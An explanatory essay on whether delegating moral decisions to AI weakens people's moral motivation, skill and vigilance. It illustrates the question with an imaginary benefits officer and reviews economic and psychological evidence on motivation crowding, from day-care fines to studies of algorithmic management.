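# Does handing moral decisions to AI crowd out human moral motivation and skill?

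## What would it mean for AI to crowd out moral motivation or skill?

Economists and psychologists use the term *crowding out* when an outside intervention weakens a person's own motivation. The intervention they have studied most is money. *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* (Gneezy, Meier and Rey-Biel, 2011) gives the example of paying a child to learn to read, which may work in the short term but leave the child less inclined to enjoy books later in life. *Crowding in* is the reverse, when an intervention strengthens a person's own motivation. People now hand moral decisions to artificial intelligence (AI), or supervise it while it makes them. This raises the related question of whether they might come to care less about those decisions or lose the ability to make them well.

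An imaginary benefits officer decides a city's hardship claims from people who cannot pay their rent or heating. For ten years she has read every file, phoned claimants whose papers were incomplete, and sometimes stayed late to arrange an emergency payment that the rules allowed but did not require. Then the city installs an AI system that reads the file, reaches a decision and drafts the letter. Her job is now to approve the system's decisions, forty a day instead of the twelve she used to make herself. A year later she hardly phones anyone, and she approves a refusal for a man who missed a deadline because he was in hospital.

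### What could have weakened

One possibility is that she no longer cares as much. Moral motivation is a person's readiness to do what they think is right for its own sake, even when it requires some sacrifice; for the officer, the sacrifice was the phone call and the late evening. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) use a similar definition in *Rage against the authority machines*, which discusses AI systems that give moral advice. They conclude that following good advice does not by itself make anyone a better moral agent, because the reason for acting has to come from inside the person. An officer who follows a humane AI may therefore send humane letters while her own moral motivation stays the same or declines.

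Or she may still care but judge less well. Moral skill is the learned ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, weigh it and act on it well. With the hospital file, that means spotting that the admission came just before the deadline, seeing that it excuses the delay, and finding the rule that lets her pay. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) separates skill from motivation. Some people know how to act well but do so unreliably or only for non-moral reasons, while others sincerely want to do right but fail because they lack the skill. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that the skill comes from repeated practice. For example, people become good at honesty by telling the truth often enough to learn whom to tell, when, and how much.

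Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill, or the failure to acquire it, from lack of practice. If people build moral skill by practicing, a machine that takes over the practice could erode it. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, suggests that technology could also train moral skills, but thinks market and cultural forces do not currently push it in that direction. Most writing on this subject is conceptual, as *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) notes, so the evidence for moral deskilling is much less developed than the idea.

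The officer might also have kept her values and judgement but not been paying attention. Vigilance here means sustained attention to whether an AI's output is wrong or harmful, with readiness to step in. Psychologists often define it more narrowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, and gives the example of a driver on a long, straight, nearly empty highway. Approving the output of a mostly accurate AI is a lot like that drive. A related term is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag.

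Loss of moral motivation and loss of moral skill need different remedies. An ethics course would not help an officer who knows what to look for but has stopped opening the files.

### Delegating, taking advice, overseeing

The officer's role in relation to the AI also matters. Delegation means letting an AI make or carry out a choice that the person would otherwise have made. For example, the officer gives the system the week's claims and a general instruction to stay within budget, the system decides the claims, and the letters go out. With AI advice, the AI recommends or argues and the person still makes the choice, so the officer reads the recommendation to refuse a claim and the reasons for it, then decides. In human oversight, a person, the overseer, monitors an AI that decides or acts, and has the power to correct or stop it.

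Delegation, advice and oversight carry different risks. Delegation distances a person from the result, which can lead to responsibility shifting, in which she feels less responsible, or others hold her less responsible, because someone or something else made the choice. The worry with advice is deference. Landes and colleagues argue that an adviser that gives verdicts without explaining them lets people act on its recommendations without thinking about or understanding them. Oversight depends most on vigilance, but an attentive overseer must also recognise a wrong and care enough to interrupt the process.

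These roles overlap in real jobs. On paper, the officer may be taking advice, since nothing is final until she approves it. If she has only a minute per file, she is closer to an overseer, and if she approves files without opening them, she has delegated the decision. So the results of an experiment on people who delegate a choice to an AI may not apply to people who supervise an AI, even if the software is identical.

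### Why worse behaviour is not proof

The missing phone calls and the wrongful refusal during the officer's year with the AI do not show that it crowded out her moral motivation. At least two other explanations could account for them without any change in her motives.

One route is through moral cost, which is the guilt, or loss of good opinion in one's own or others' eyes, that a person expects from doing wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, argue that a machine may lower this cost when it lets people set a vague goal and leave the dishonest part unstated. Suppose the officer's manager wants to spend less. The manager would find it hard to write "refuse everyone who missed the deadline, including people in hospital". Moving a dial towards "savings" is easier, even if the same people end up with nothing. She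 could do this because the moral cost is lower, while still disliking injustice as much as before.

The other explanation is that checking has become less worthwhile. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers choose whether to hand a task to an AI and whether to verify the result, depending on what verification is worth to them privately. Adding a small reward for verification makes more of the workers check without changing their values. Likewise, making verification less valuable can lead workers to stop checking without changing their values. As an invented example, suppose the officer would give up 200 minutes of her own time to prevent one wrongful refusal, and a proper check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. When the AI gets one file in ten wrong, a check is worth 20 minutes to her on average, so she checks. When the AI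 improves to one error in a hundred files, a check is worth two minutes, so she stops, although her concern for the claimants, measured by those 200 minutes, is unchanged.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) offer an account of this kind for everyday users of AI, who they suggest often check less because a closer look doesn't seem worth the effort. They also warn that activity is a poor sign of oversight. An officer can scroll, click and query the system all day without examining the substance of a single decision, so counting her clicks would overstate her vigilance. She may also care more about the decisions than the number of her checks suggests.

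The average level of moral concern in an office can fall even if nobody in it changes. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model a population in which some people are selfish and others will cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. An AI that rules out cheating lets the second group commit to cooperating, and cooperation can rise. But selfish people can then exploit these cooperators, do better materially, and become more common over time. Ao and Wu distinguish this from "within-person erosion of moral preferences", because no individual's preferences change in the model. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if the most conscientious officers found the new work dispiriting and resigned, since each departure would lower the average level of concern. A study of whether AI changes people therefore has to follow the same people over time.

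### A stronger test

A better test is to take the AI away. Wrongdoing feels less bad and checking achieves little because the AI is involved, so the effects of both should largely disappear without it. Any change in the officer herself should still show when she decides claims on her own again.

In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) distinguish "state-dependent" preferences, which respond to the situation and revert with it, from "endogenous" preferences, which have themselves been reshaped and so last. For example, both of them began eating a lot more pasta after moving to Italy. They may have only been following local custom, or they may have come to like pasta more. What they eat after going home to Bogotá or Santa Fe would show which.

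The test needs two comparisons. The officer's own behaviour before the AI arrived shows whether she has changed, but a great deal else may have happened in that year, such as budget cuts or a harsh new manager. So researchers also need officers who worked through the same period and never had the AI. Imagine that before the AI both groups phone 60 of every 100 claimants with incomplete papers. After the city withdraws it, the officers who used it phone 42, and those who never had it phone 55. The first group has dropped by 18 and the second by 5, which leaves a drop of 13 to put down to the AI:

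(after − before, with AI) − (after − before, without AI) = −18 − (−5) = −13

This works best if the city randomly chooses which officers get the system. If the managers who volunteered for it already ran the more careless offices, the two groups might have diverged even without it.

Crowding out or deskilling would leave a person with less moral motivation or skill than she would have had without the AI. Landes and colleagues describe a user who acts well on an AI's advice, then falls back to where she was before once the adviser is no longer available. She made no lasting gain, but this is not crowding out or deskilling, because she lost nothing.

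Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat an effect that outlasts an incentive as "consistent with" a lasting change in preferences, but caution that other explanations are usually possible. The officer might phone fewer people because she has forgotten how to handle the calls, or because she resents getting her old workload back. Testing motivation and skill separately can help to distinguish these explanations. Motivation is easiest to see when the right answer is obvious but requires a sacrifice from her. To test skill, researchers would give her difficult files, plenty of time and no reason to cut corners.

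Vigilance is hard to test by removing the AI, because there is then no output to watch. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same AI decisions with planted errors and see who finds them. A new officer who has only ever worked with the AI has no earlier record, so we can tell whether she failed to acquire a skill only by comparing her with recruits who learned the job without it.

A more basic limitation is that withdrawal detects only lasting changes, while Bowles and Polanía-Reyes also count a loss of motivation that reverses when the intervention ends as crowding out. An officer whose concern drops whenever the AI is running and recovers as soon as it stops would pass the test. But the AI is running whenever she is at work as an overseer, so her concern would be reduced the whole time. A short experiment also can't settle much about lasting changes, because people generally learn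 new preferences slowly, over years.

### Why oversight depends on the answer

Laws and companies increasingly rely on people to catch AI's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions an overseer must meet to be morally responsible for a bad outcome. She must understand what is going wrong and how to prevent it, and her own actions must contribute to the result. An overseer who never opens the case file fails the first condition, and one whose screen has only an "approve" button will struggle to meet the second.

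But good oversight requires more than those conditions. An officer could understand that the refusal is unjust, have the power to reverse it, and let it stand because she wants to get home. She would be to blame, but the man from the hospital would still not get his money. The arrangement protects him only if the officer still cares, can still judge the case, and is still paying attention.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people may keep nominal authority over a decision but have no moral connection to the result. It also warns of the "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a position in which a person lacks meaningful control and is there to absorb the liability. Vallor argues that the risk of deskilling remains significant in the armed forces even with a "human on the loop", someone who monitors an autonomous system and can intervene.

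Even if the AI decides hardship claims better than the officer ever did, her loss of moral motivation and skill may still matter. Vallor and Landes and colleagues argue that moral skill is worth having in itself, and that people who could not act justly without a machine's help would be diminished by that dependence. Not everyone will accept that, but the AI will also still make some mistakes. Unless those mistakes are tolerable, someone has to catch them, and in the benefits office that is the officer's job. A more accurate AI leaves her fewer mistakes to catch, but also less practice at catching them and less reason to look.

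## How does motivation crowding work, and how strong is the evidence?

Most of what researchers know about crowding out comes from studies of payments, fines and workplace controls. These studies leave little doubt that an outside incentive can weaken the motive it was meant to support. It is much less clear how often this happens outside the laboratory and how long it lasts.

### From blood donation to crowding theory

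The British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss brought the idea to economists' attention in the early 1970s with *The Gift Relationship*, a book about blood donation. He argued that paying people for a socially useful act can backfire by encouraging a "market mentality" about something they used to do for others. Few economists accepted this, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think they had good reasons at the time, since there was little hard evidence that unselfish motives affected behaviour much, and even less that payment undermined them.

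More than thirty years later, Mellström and Johannesson tested the claim on 262 Swedish students, who could take a health exam to become blood donors. An offer of payment cut the share of women willing to take the exam from 52 to 30 percent but made no difference among men. The drop disappeared when students could give the payment to charity instead, so Titmuss was right about some donors and some kinds of payment.

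Psychologists came to a similar idea. In 1971 Edward Deci had students work on puzzles over three sessions and paid one group for each solution, but only in the second session. He watched what the students did during breaks, when they could do whatever they liked. After the payments stopped, the paid group tended to spend less of this free time on the puzzles than it had at the start. Deci was studying enjoyment, whereas Titmuss was writing about something closer to duty, and the two may not respond to money in the same way.

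Frey and Jegen trace the economic theory of crowding to two separate literatures. In *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (1997), the Swiss economist Bruno Frey argues that a higher price or stricter regulation can, under identifiable conditions, reduce a person's own motivation to do a task. This works against the ordinary price effect, in which people do more of something when it pays better, so behaviour depends on which effect is larger.

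### How a payment can backfire

Economic models usually assume that moral motives and incentives affect behaviour separately and add together, which economists call the separability assumption. If it holds, a subsidy changes behaviour only by changing what an action costs or pays, and it adds as much to a generous person's contribution as to a selfish one's. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes gathered fifty economic experiments that test the assumption, with more than 26,000 participants in 36 countries, and found violations in every type of game they examined.

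Without separability, an incentive also has an indirect effect. Let a be how much of the action a person does, s the size of the incentive, and v her moral motivation:

da/ds = direct effect + (effect of v on a) × (effect of s on v)

The direct effect of a payment is that the money makes the act more attractive. The rest of its effect works through the person's moral motivation, and is negative if the payment crowds that motivation out and positive if it crowds it in. This indirect effect can't be negative for someone who never had any moral motivation to crowd out.

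Take an invented volunteer who gives 10 hours a month to a food bank. Suppose her hours equal the payment in euros per hour plus her motivation, so a = s + v, and v is 10 when nobody pays her. Now suppose that any payment at all, however small, cuts v to 6, and that each euro takes off another 0.3. With a payment her hours become:

a = s + (6 − 0.3s) = 6 + 0.7s

| Payment per hour | Hours if motivation stayed at 10 | Actual hours | Motivation (v) |
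|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| €3 | 13 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| €5.70 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| €10 | 20 | 13 | 3 |

If the food bank pays less than about €5.70 an hour, it gets fewer hours than it used to get for free. The fall in motivation from 10 to 6 is categorical crowding out, which depends only on whether there is an incentive. The further loss of 0.3 per euro is marginal crowding out, which grows with the size of the incentive. The derivative (1 − 0.3 = 0.7) reflects only the marginal part, because the categorical part happens all at once when payment is introduced.

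At €10, the payment raises her hours from 10 to 13, but she would have worked 20 if her motivation hadn't fallen by 70 percent. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn that researchers often conclude there was no crowding out because the incentive moved behaviour in the intended direction. To tell whether crowding out occurred, researchers need to know what people would have done had their motives stayed the same, and many experiments don't show this.

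Irlenbusch and Ruchala asked 192 German students to contribute to a group project. Without a bonus, the students gave 37 units, while purely selfish players would have given 25. A small bonus for the top contributor made no significant difference. A large one raised contributions to 53, but purely selfish players would have given 50 in that condition. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate from these figures that the mere presence of a bonus removed 21 percent of what students gave beyond the selfish amount, and that each unit of bonus raised contributions by about a quarter less than it would have if bonuses didn't affect generosity.

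### Four reasons motivation might fall

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish four mechanisms. None of them strictly requires money, which is why they might also apply to AI.

One mechanism is that an incentive can reveal something about whoever set it. Fehr and Rockenbach ran a trust game with 238 German students, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Some investors could threaten a fine if they got back less than they had asked for. Two-thirds of them made the threat, and the third who didn't earned 50 percent more. The threat reduced returns most when the investor asked for most of the gains. In those cases trustees returned 22 percent of what they could have kept, compared with 60 percent when the investor had chosen not to threaten a fine. When the request left the trustee at least half the gains, the threat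 made no significant difference. Trustees may therefore have been reacting to greed rather than to the fine itself. But a large demand also costs more to meet, so selfish trustees may have preferred to pay the fine.

Incentives also affect what sort of behaviour people think is appropriate. Anthropologists and economists ran two games in fifteen societies, from hunter-gatherers to factory workers in Accra. In the first, a player divides money with a passive recipient. The second adds an onlooker who can pay to fine the player for a division the onlooker dislikes. Players gave significantly more under the threat of a fine in only two of the fifteen populations, and significantly less in four. In the game without fines, Muslims and Christians gave 23 percent more than people outside the world religions. In the game with fines, this difference was only 7 percent as large. The players seem to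 have stopped treating the division as a moral matter once they could be fined for it.

Incentives can also reduce a person's sense of autonomy. Warneken and Tomasello studied children under two, who eagerly help an adult reach a dropped object. After the researchers rewarded them with a toy for helping, the children helped 40 percent less often. They probably didn't take the toy as a bad sign about the adult, so a likelier explanation is that the reward made helping feel like compliance instead of something they had chosen to do.

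The last mechanism is slower and affects how people acquire their values. In a model by Hwang and Bowles, people copy behavior partly because it pays and partly because it seems common. A subsidy makes helping pay better, but it also gives onlookers another explanation for each helpful act ("he did it for the money"). People who would help without the subsidy then seem rarer than they are, and fewer people copy them. A short experiment can at best test this indirectly, by checking whether an effect outlasts the incentive. In a Swiss experiment by Falkinger and colleagues, players who had experienced an incentive scheme contributed 26 percent less after it ended than players who had never had one.

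Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found that framing may have played a part in about half of the fifty studies, information in 29 percent, autonomy in 25 percent and learning in 18 percent, with many studies fitting more than one mechanism. Few researchers designed their experiments to tell the mechanisms apart, so these shares are only rough.

### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price*, in which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four charged nothing. A babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time, so the fine was small but not trivial. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without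 explanation.

Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. While it was in force they averaged about 16, and in the four weeks after it ended, about 19. The control centres drifted down from 10 to about 8. Comparing the first four weeks with the last four, as in the withdrawal test for the benefits officer, gives an increase of about 12 late pick-ups a week:

(18.7 − 8.0) − (8.3 − 10.0) = 12.4

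"A Fine Is a Price" gives the popular reading in its title, that parents had felt obliged to be on time and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. But Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that involves no loss of moral motivation. The parents' contract didn't cover lateness, so they could only guess what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might exclude their child. The fine led them to believe that 10 shekels was probably the worst they had to fear. Over a few weeks of being late, parents found that nothing else happened, so they had no reason to become more careful when the fine was removed. This explains why lateness rose and why it stayed high, even if parents felt just as bad about the teachers as before.

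The result has been replicated once, but not independently. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres and recorded lateness for individual families. They also got the managers' consent for the economist Ariel Rubinstein to call and ask about the study. Lateness again rose under the fine, and rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. This fits the moral explanation slightly less well, since crowding out should be strongest in people with the most moral motivation to lose, and those might be the punctual families. But lateness is a poor measure of conscience, since parents with long commutes may care as much as anyone.

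In a laboratory experiment, *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) distinguished selfish participants from pro-social ones. They paid participants in advance for a task, and anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some participants faced no fine for this, some a low fine and some a proportionate one, payable to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three conditions, but the fines made selfish participants more reliable and pro-social participants less so. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could see it as compensating the partner, pro-social participants became more reliable than before. This is better evidence than the Haifa study that people can treat a fine as a price, and it shows how a study reporting only averages could miss crowding out.

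Fines for late parents can also work. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced them in its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that monthly late pick-ups fell from about 159 to 96. The town had consulted parents first and explained that the fine was a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. It also charged more for longer delays and for parents with higher incomes, and could exclude children in extreme cases. Any of these could account for the difference from Haifa. The threat of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's information explanation particularly well, because parents in Asnières knew they could face something worse than a fine. The study also compares one year with the next in a single town, so something else may have contributed.

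### Nuclear waste and the hidden costs of control

Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, first without compensation and then with it. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about their 1997 study, gives the results for two samples. When compensation was offered, acceptance fell from 50.8 to 24.6 percent among 305 residents and from 41.0 to 27.4 percent among 206 others. The amount offered made no difference, which is consistent with purely categorical crowding out.

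These drops are striking, but the residents were answering a survey question, and saying no had no consequences for them. In a more recent randomised choice experiment, by contrast, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant a waste repository nearby, and that economic incentives reduced this reluctance. They asked about support for nuclear energy as well as for the site, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the evidence doesn't support a general rule that compensation turns people against a local facility.

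Control can have similar effects to money. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld with 804 Swiss students, one player acted as an employee and chose how much to produce, at their own cost and for an employer's benefit. The employer could impose a minimum or leave the choice to the employee. Employees produced less when the employer imposed a minimum than when they were trusted, although on standard assumptions the employer should always impose one, because a selfish employee would otherwise produce nothing. More than half of employees did only the minimum when the employer imposed one. Controlling employers earned half as much as trusting ones when the minimum was low, and a third less when it was medium. Most employers seem to have expected this, since fewer than a third imposed the minimum in those two conditions.

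Most employees said afterwards that the minimum was a sign of distrust, and the employers who imposed it did expect less of them. The result therefore mixes two of the mechanisms, lost autonomy and bad news about the employer. Schnedler and Vadovic later found no negative reaction when employees set the controls themselves, which suggests that limiting people's choices isn't enough to cause one. The existence of the effect is better established than its size. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the low and medium conditions in four student samples and again found hidden costs of control, but these were usually smaller than its benefits to the employer.

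### What the larger bodies of evidence show

Studies like these became famous partly because their results were surprising, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, gives a better idea of what usually happens. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies on whether paying people improves their performance. They also corrected for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report striking results and leave out dull ones. One sign of this bias is that the least precise studies report the largest effects, because a noisy study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. The correction estimates what the effect would be without that pattern.

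After correction, the effect of incentives in field experiments shrank to zero or close to it, regardless of the task, the size of the reward or the people involved. In laboratory experiments, it shrank to a correlation of 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The average effect is not negative, which counts against the idea that payment usually backfires. Crowding out could still be common, though, because the average would also be near zero if the direct effect of the money and the loss of motivation roughly cancelled out, as they did in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment. Cala and colleagues point out that their results also don't fit the psychological theory neatly. The theory predicts crowding out only for interesting tasks, but incentives had almost no effect on dull tasks either. The researchers suggest that rewards may distract people from the work, or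 that poor measurement may have hidden real effects.

Psychologists' meta-analyses have conflicting results. The most cited, by Deci, Koestner and Ryan in 1999, found that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation, but others had less clear results. None of the psychological meta-analyses that Cala and colleagues reviewed had corrected for publication bias. Many of the underlying experiments are very small. In a review of 82 papers on related questions, the median number of participants per condition was 15.

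It is also hard to generalise from these experiments to ordinary life. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes' fifty studies mostly use games about sharing and cooperation, where people have plenty of moral motivation to lose, so they provide little evidence about paying someone to clean hotel rooms. Behaviour in such games is at least somewhat related to behaviour elsewhere. Brazilian shrimp fishers who were more cooperative and patient in experiments also cut larger holes in their traps, which let young shrimp escape and protected everyone's future catch.

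### After the payments stop

As with the benefits officer and her AI, the way to find out whether any damage lasts is to take the incentive away.

The largest body of evidence on this concerns payments for conservation, such as paying farmers or fishers to protect a forest or a fishery. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* pools 44,540 decisions made in experimental games by 2,894 people who use such resources in real life. Payments increased conservation while they lasted, and after they ended, people on average conserved no less than if they had never been paid. However, the meta-analysis raises doubts about how well these games represent real land use.

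A study of Covid-19 vaccination in Sweden is one of the cleanest tests of whether paying people for one good deed makes them less willing to do others unpaid. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) followed people who had been randomly offered payment for a first dose. Using vaccination records and surveys, they found that the offer did not reduce later, unpaid vaccination or harm people's morals or trust. Their data were good enough to rule out even small negative effects.

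By contrast, *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which cooperation stayed lower after incentives were removed. The experiments use a gift-exchange game, in which an employer offers a wage and a worker decides how much effort to give in return. Workers usually respond to generous wages with more effort, even when they could take the money and do nothing. This voluntary effort was lower after a period of contracts with explicit incentives, including between partners who dealt with each other repeatedly.

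Most of the drop in effort came from employers offering lower wages. Workers responded to any given wage much as they had before, so they were about as ready to repay generosity. The incentives mainly weakened the exchange of generous wages for extra effort. Looking at effort alone could make this seem like an increase in workers' selfishness.

This may also help explain why the conservation and vaccination studies found no lasting harm. A person deciding whether to get vaccinated has no employer who might become less generous. But this explanation is a guess, and the studies differ in many other ways.

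### When crowding out is likely

Crowding out weakens a motive people already have, so it is most likely among those who already care. Several experiments that measured people's values separately found the most crowding out among those with the strongest values. Crowding out is also more likely to leave everyone worse off when the incentive is small, because any payment, however small, can weaken the motive, and a small one adds little reason to act. Israeli students collecting charitable donations door to door raised the most with no reward, less with a large one, and the least with a small one.

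The effect of an incentive also depends on who sets it and why. People react badly to a fine from someone who seems to be exploiting or controlling them, but quite differently to one from an equal with nothing to gain. In public goods games, players contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and some free ride by letting the others pay. When other players can spend their own money to fine these free riders, the free riders tend to contribute more afterwards, even if the person who fined them will never play with them again. Messages of disapproval that cost the free riders nothing also raise contributions, so the fear of losing money can't be the whole explanation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think shame is the likely cause.

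That is an example of crowding in, which they found in 31 percent of their fifty studies. Another comes from Colombian villagers playing a game about a shared natural resource. A small fine for taking too much led them to hold back more than the fine alone could explain, and raising it had almost no further effect. The fine seems to have reminded them that overuse harmed everybody. Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic bags may have worked similarly. It followed a large publicity campaign about the harm the bags did, and their use fell by 94 percent within two weeks. By contrast, the day-care centres in Haifa gave parents no reason for their fine.

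Crowding out isn't always a reason to give up on incentives. If a payment works less well than expected, a larger one may work. It is harder to predict how people will respond to an incentive. When Bohnet and colleagues gave investors in a trust game the option of punishing trustees who let them down, the share of investors willing to trust their partner rose among Saudis and fell among Americans.

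## Does the theory apply when no one is paid?

The AI system in the benefits office doesn't pay or fine anyone, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point to psychology experiments in which close supervision or an arbitrary deadline affected people's enjoyment of an activity much as a reward did. Taking over a decision is different from supervising someone or setting a deadline, though, and researchers have mostly studied AI that manages or grades people rather than AI that makes moral decisions for them. Applying the four mechanisms to the benefits officer is therefore largely inference.

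### An AI as a sign of distrust

Officers may take a city's decision to install an AI as a sign that the city doesn't trust their judgement. If so, they should lose much more motivation when their managers bought the AI because of past mistakes than when a new law requires every city to use one. If they react the same way in both cases, distrust is probably not the explanation.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, came close to testing this. They paired 244 workers, nearly all students, with employers and paid the workers for each slider they moved to the exact middle of its scale. In some rounds, workers had to reach a minimum number of sliders or earn nothing. An employer decided whether to impose the minimum for some workers, and an algorithm decided for others. Workers later rated their motivation out of five. An employer's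 minimum lowered the average rating from 4.01 to 3.39, but an algorithm's minimum made almost no difference (3.83 without it and 3.81 with it). Workers seem to have minded the same minimum only when another person had chosen it.

The workers' behaviour fits the distrust explanation less well. Output rose by about two sliders, from an average in the high twenties, when an employer set a minimum, but did not change when an algorithm set it. Workers who had faced a minimum were also less likely to send their employer any money in a later trust game, even if the algorithm had imposed it and the employer had no say. No employer in the experiment chose to use the algorithm, whereas a city that installs an AI makes a choice its officers can resent. A better test would let some employers choose whether to introduce an AI and use a lottery to decide for the others.

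Workers may also take less offence at an AI's judgement than at a manager's. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) compared 382 workers under human, AI and mixed management. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40 percent, but this didn't harm workers' motivation or sense of fairness, apparently because they reacted less emotionally to an AI's evaluation.

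On the other hand, *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation*, by Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, found in five studies with 3,153 participants that algorithmic management made people less motivated to help others. The Technical University of Munich's account of the research (TUM, 2024) describes one study in which participants read about a manager who either worked alone or used an algorithm. Their motivation fell when the manager used the algorithm to evaluate performance, but not when the manager used it for scheduling. This fits the distrust explanation, because evaluating performance involves judging workers, unlike scheduling. But the participants only read about a workplace, and people working in one may react differently.

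### When a moral question looks technical

An officer whose screen shows "eligibility score: 0.31" may start asking whether the score is accurate instead of whether the refusal is fair. This would be a framing effect, like the one fines may have had on the parents in Haifa. But while a payment or fine can suggest that self-interest is acceptable, a score suggests that accuracy matters, and an officer who tries hard to be accurate may still serve claimants well. So the AI could narrow what she notices without making her more selfish.

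Researchers could test the framing explanation by giving officers identical files and AI recommendations, but showing half of them a score and the other half a sentence about what the claimant stands to lose. If the explanation is right, the officers who see scores should mention fairness and hardship less often when they explain their decisions, and should be less willing to stay late for a claimant. If both groups give the same reasons and are equally willing to stay late, the explanation is wrong, at least for this kind of score. Unlike a reaction to distrust, a framing effect should appear even if nobody in the office chose the AI.

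No study tests this directly, but Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, tried making an AI seem less technical. They asked 1,491 volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity, telling some that people would grade the messages and others that an AI would. One group was told that the AI would look for sympathetic, moving and relatable messages. These volunteers were much more likely than others with an AI grader to expect emotional language to do well, but they worked no harder and thought no better of the grading. This is only weak evidence against a framing effect, because AI grading had reduced unpaid volunteers' writing time by only about seven seconds on average, so there was little lost effort to restore. Writing an appeal is also different from deciding whether to refuse someone money.

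### Imposed and chosen systems

If the autonomy mechanism is right, an AI will harm officers' motivation more when their employer imposes it than when they choose it. To keep volunteers from skewing the comparison, researchers could ask every officer whether she wants the system, then give a random half their choice and impose the system on the rest. All the officers who wanted it would get it, but only some of them would have had a choice. If these officers are equally motivated a year later whether or not they had a choice, the lack of choice did not harm their motivation.

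The experiment would also have to give everyone the same final say, because an officer whose decisions the AI can override has less reason to prepare them carefully, whatever she feels about her autonomy.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's results give some reason to doubt that losing autonomy is enough to reduce motivation. A minimum set by an algorithm restricted workers as much as one set by an employer, but it didn't lower their output or their stated motivation, even when it was so high that many would struggle to reach it. However, moving sliders for money is tedious, so these workers may have had little motivation to lose. An officer who values her freedom to help people might react differently.

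### Fewer occasions to form moral habits

An AI could hide good examples, as subsidies do in Hwang and Bowles' model. If it drafts the letters, a humane letter is no longer evidence that an officer cared, and new recruits see fewer examples to follow. Recruits also make fewer decisions themselves, so they have fewer chances to form the habit of phoning a claimant or staying late.

If this is right, the AI should affect recruits more than experienced officers. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that people usually acquire lasting preferences when they are young, so someone who has spent ten years deciding claims should change least. The effect should build up over years and continue after the AI is removed. It should also depend on which decisions the AI takes over, because a recruit who no longer handles routine approvals may have more time for hard cases. The hypothesis would be doubtful if recruits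 who trained with the AI were later just as willing to make sacrifices for claimants as those who trained without it.

Copying and habit also call for different remedies. If the problem is that recruits can no longer see good examples to copy, the office could mark which letters an officer wrote or changed. Marking the letters wouldn't help if recruits need to build the habit by making decisions themselves. All of this is untested.

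### Saving effort without caring less

An AI can also lead people to work less hard when none of these mechanisms is operating. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation in which a worker and an AI both look for the best option. The AI finds its answer with probability E. The worker's effort, e, is the probability that she finds hers, and more effort costs her more. She gains b if the organisation follows her preferred option. If it follows the AI's instead, she gets only a share of that, β. She keeps working harder until a little more effort would cost more than it is worth to her:

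(1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) if she has the final say

(1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI has the final say

Here g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. Suppose b = 1, β = 0.5 and g′(e) = e. When the AI finds an answer 40 percent of the time, the worker's effort is 0.8 if she has the final say and 0.6 if the AI does. When the AI improves to 80 percent, her effort falls to 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. She values the outcomes as much as before, but her effort is less likely to change the result. The economists call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

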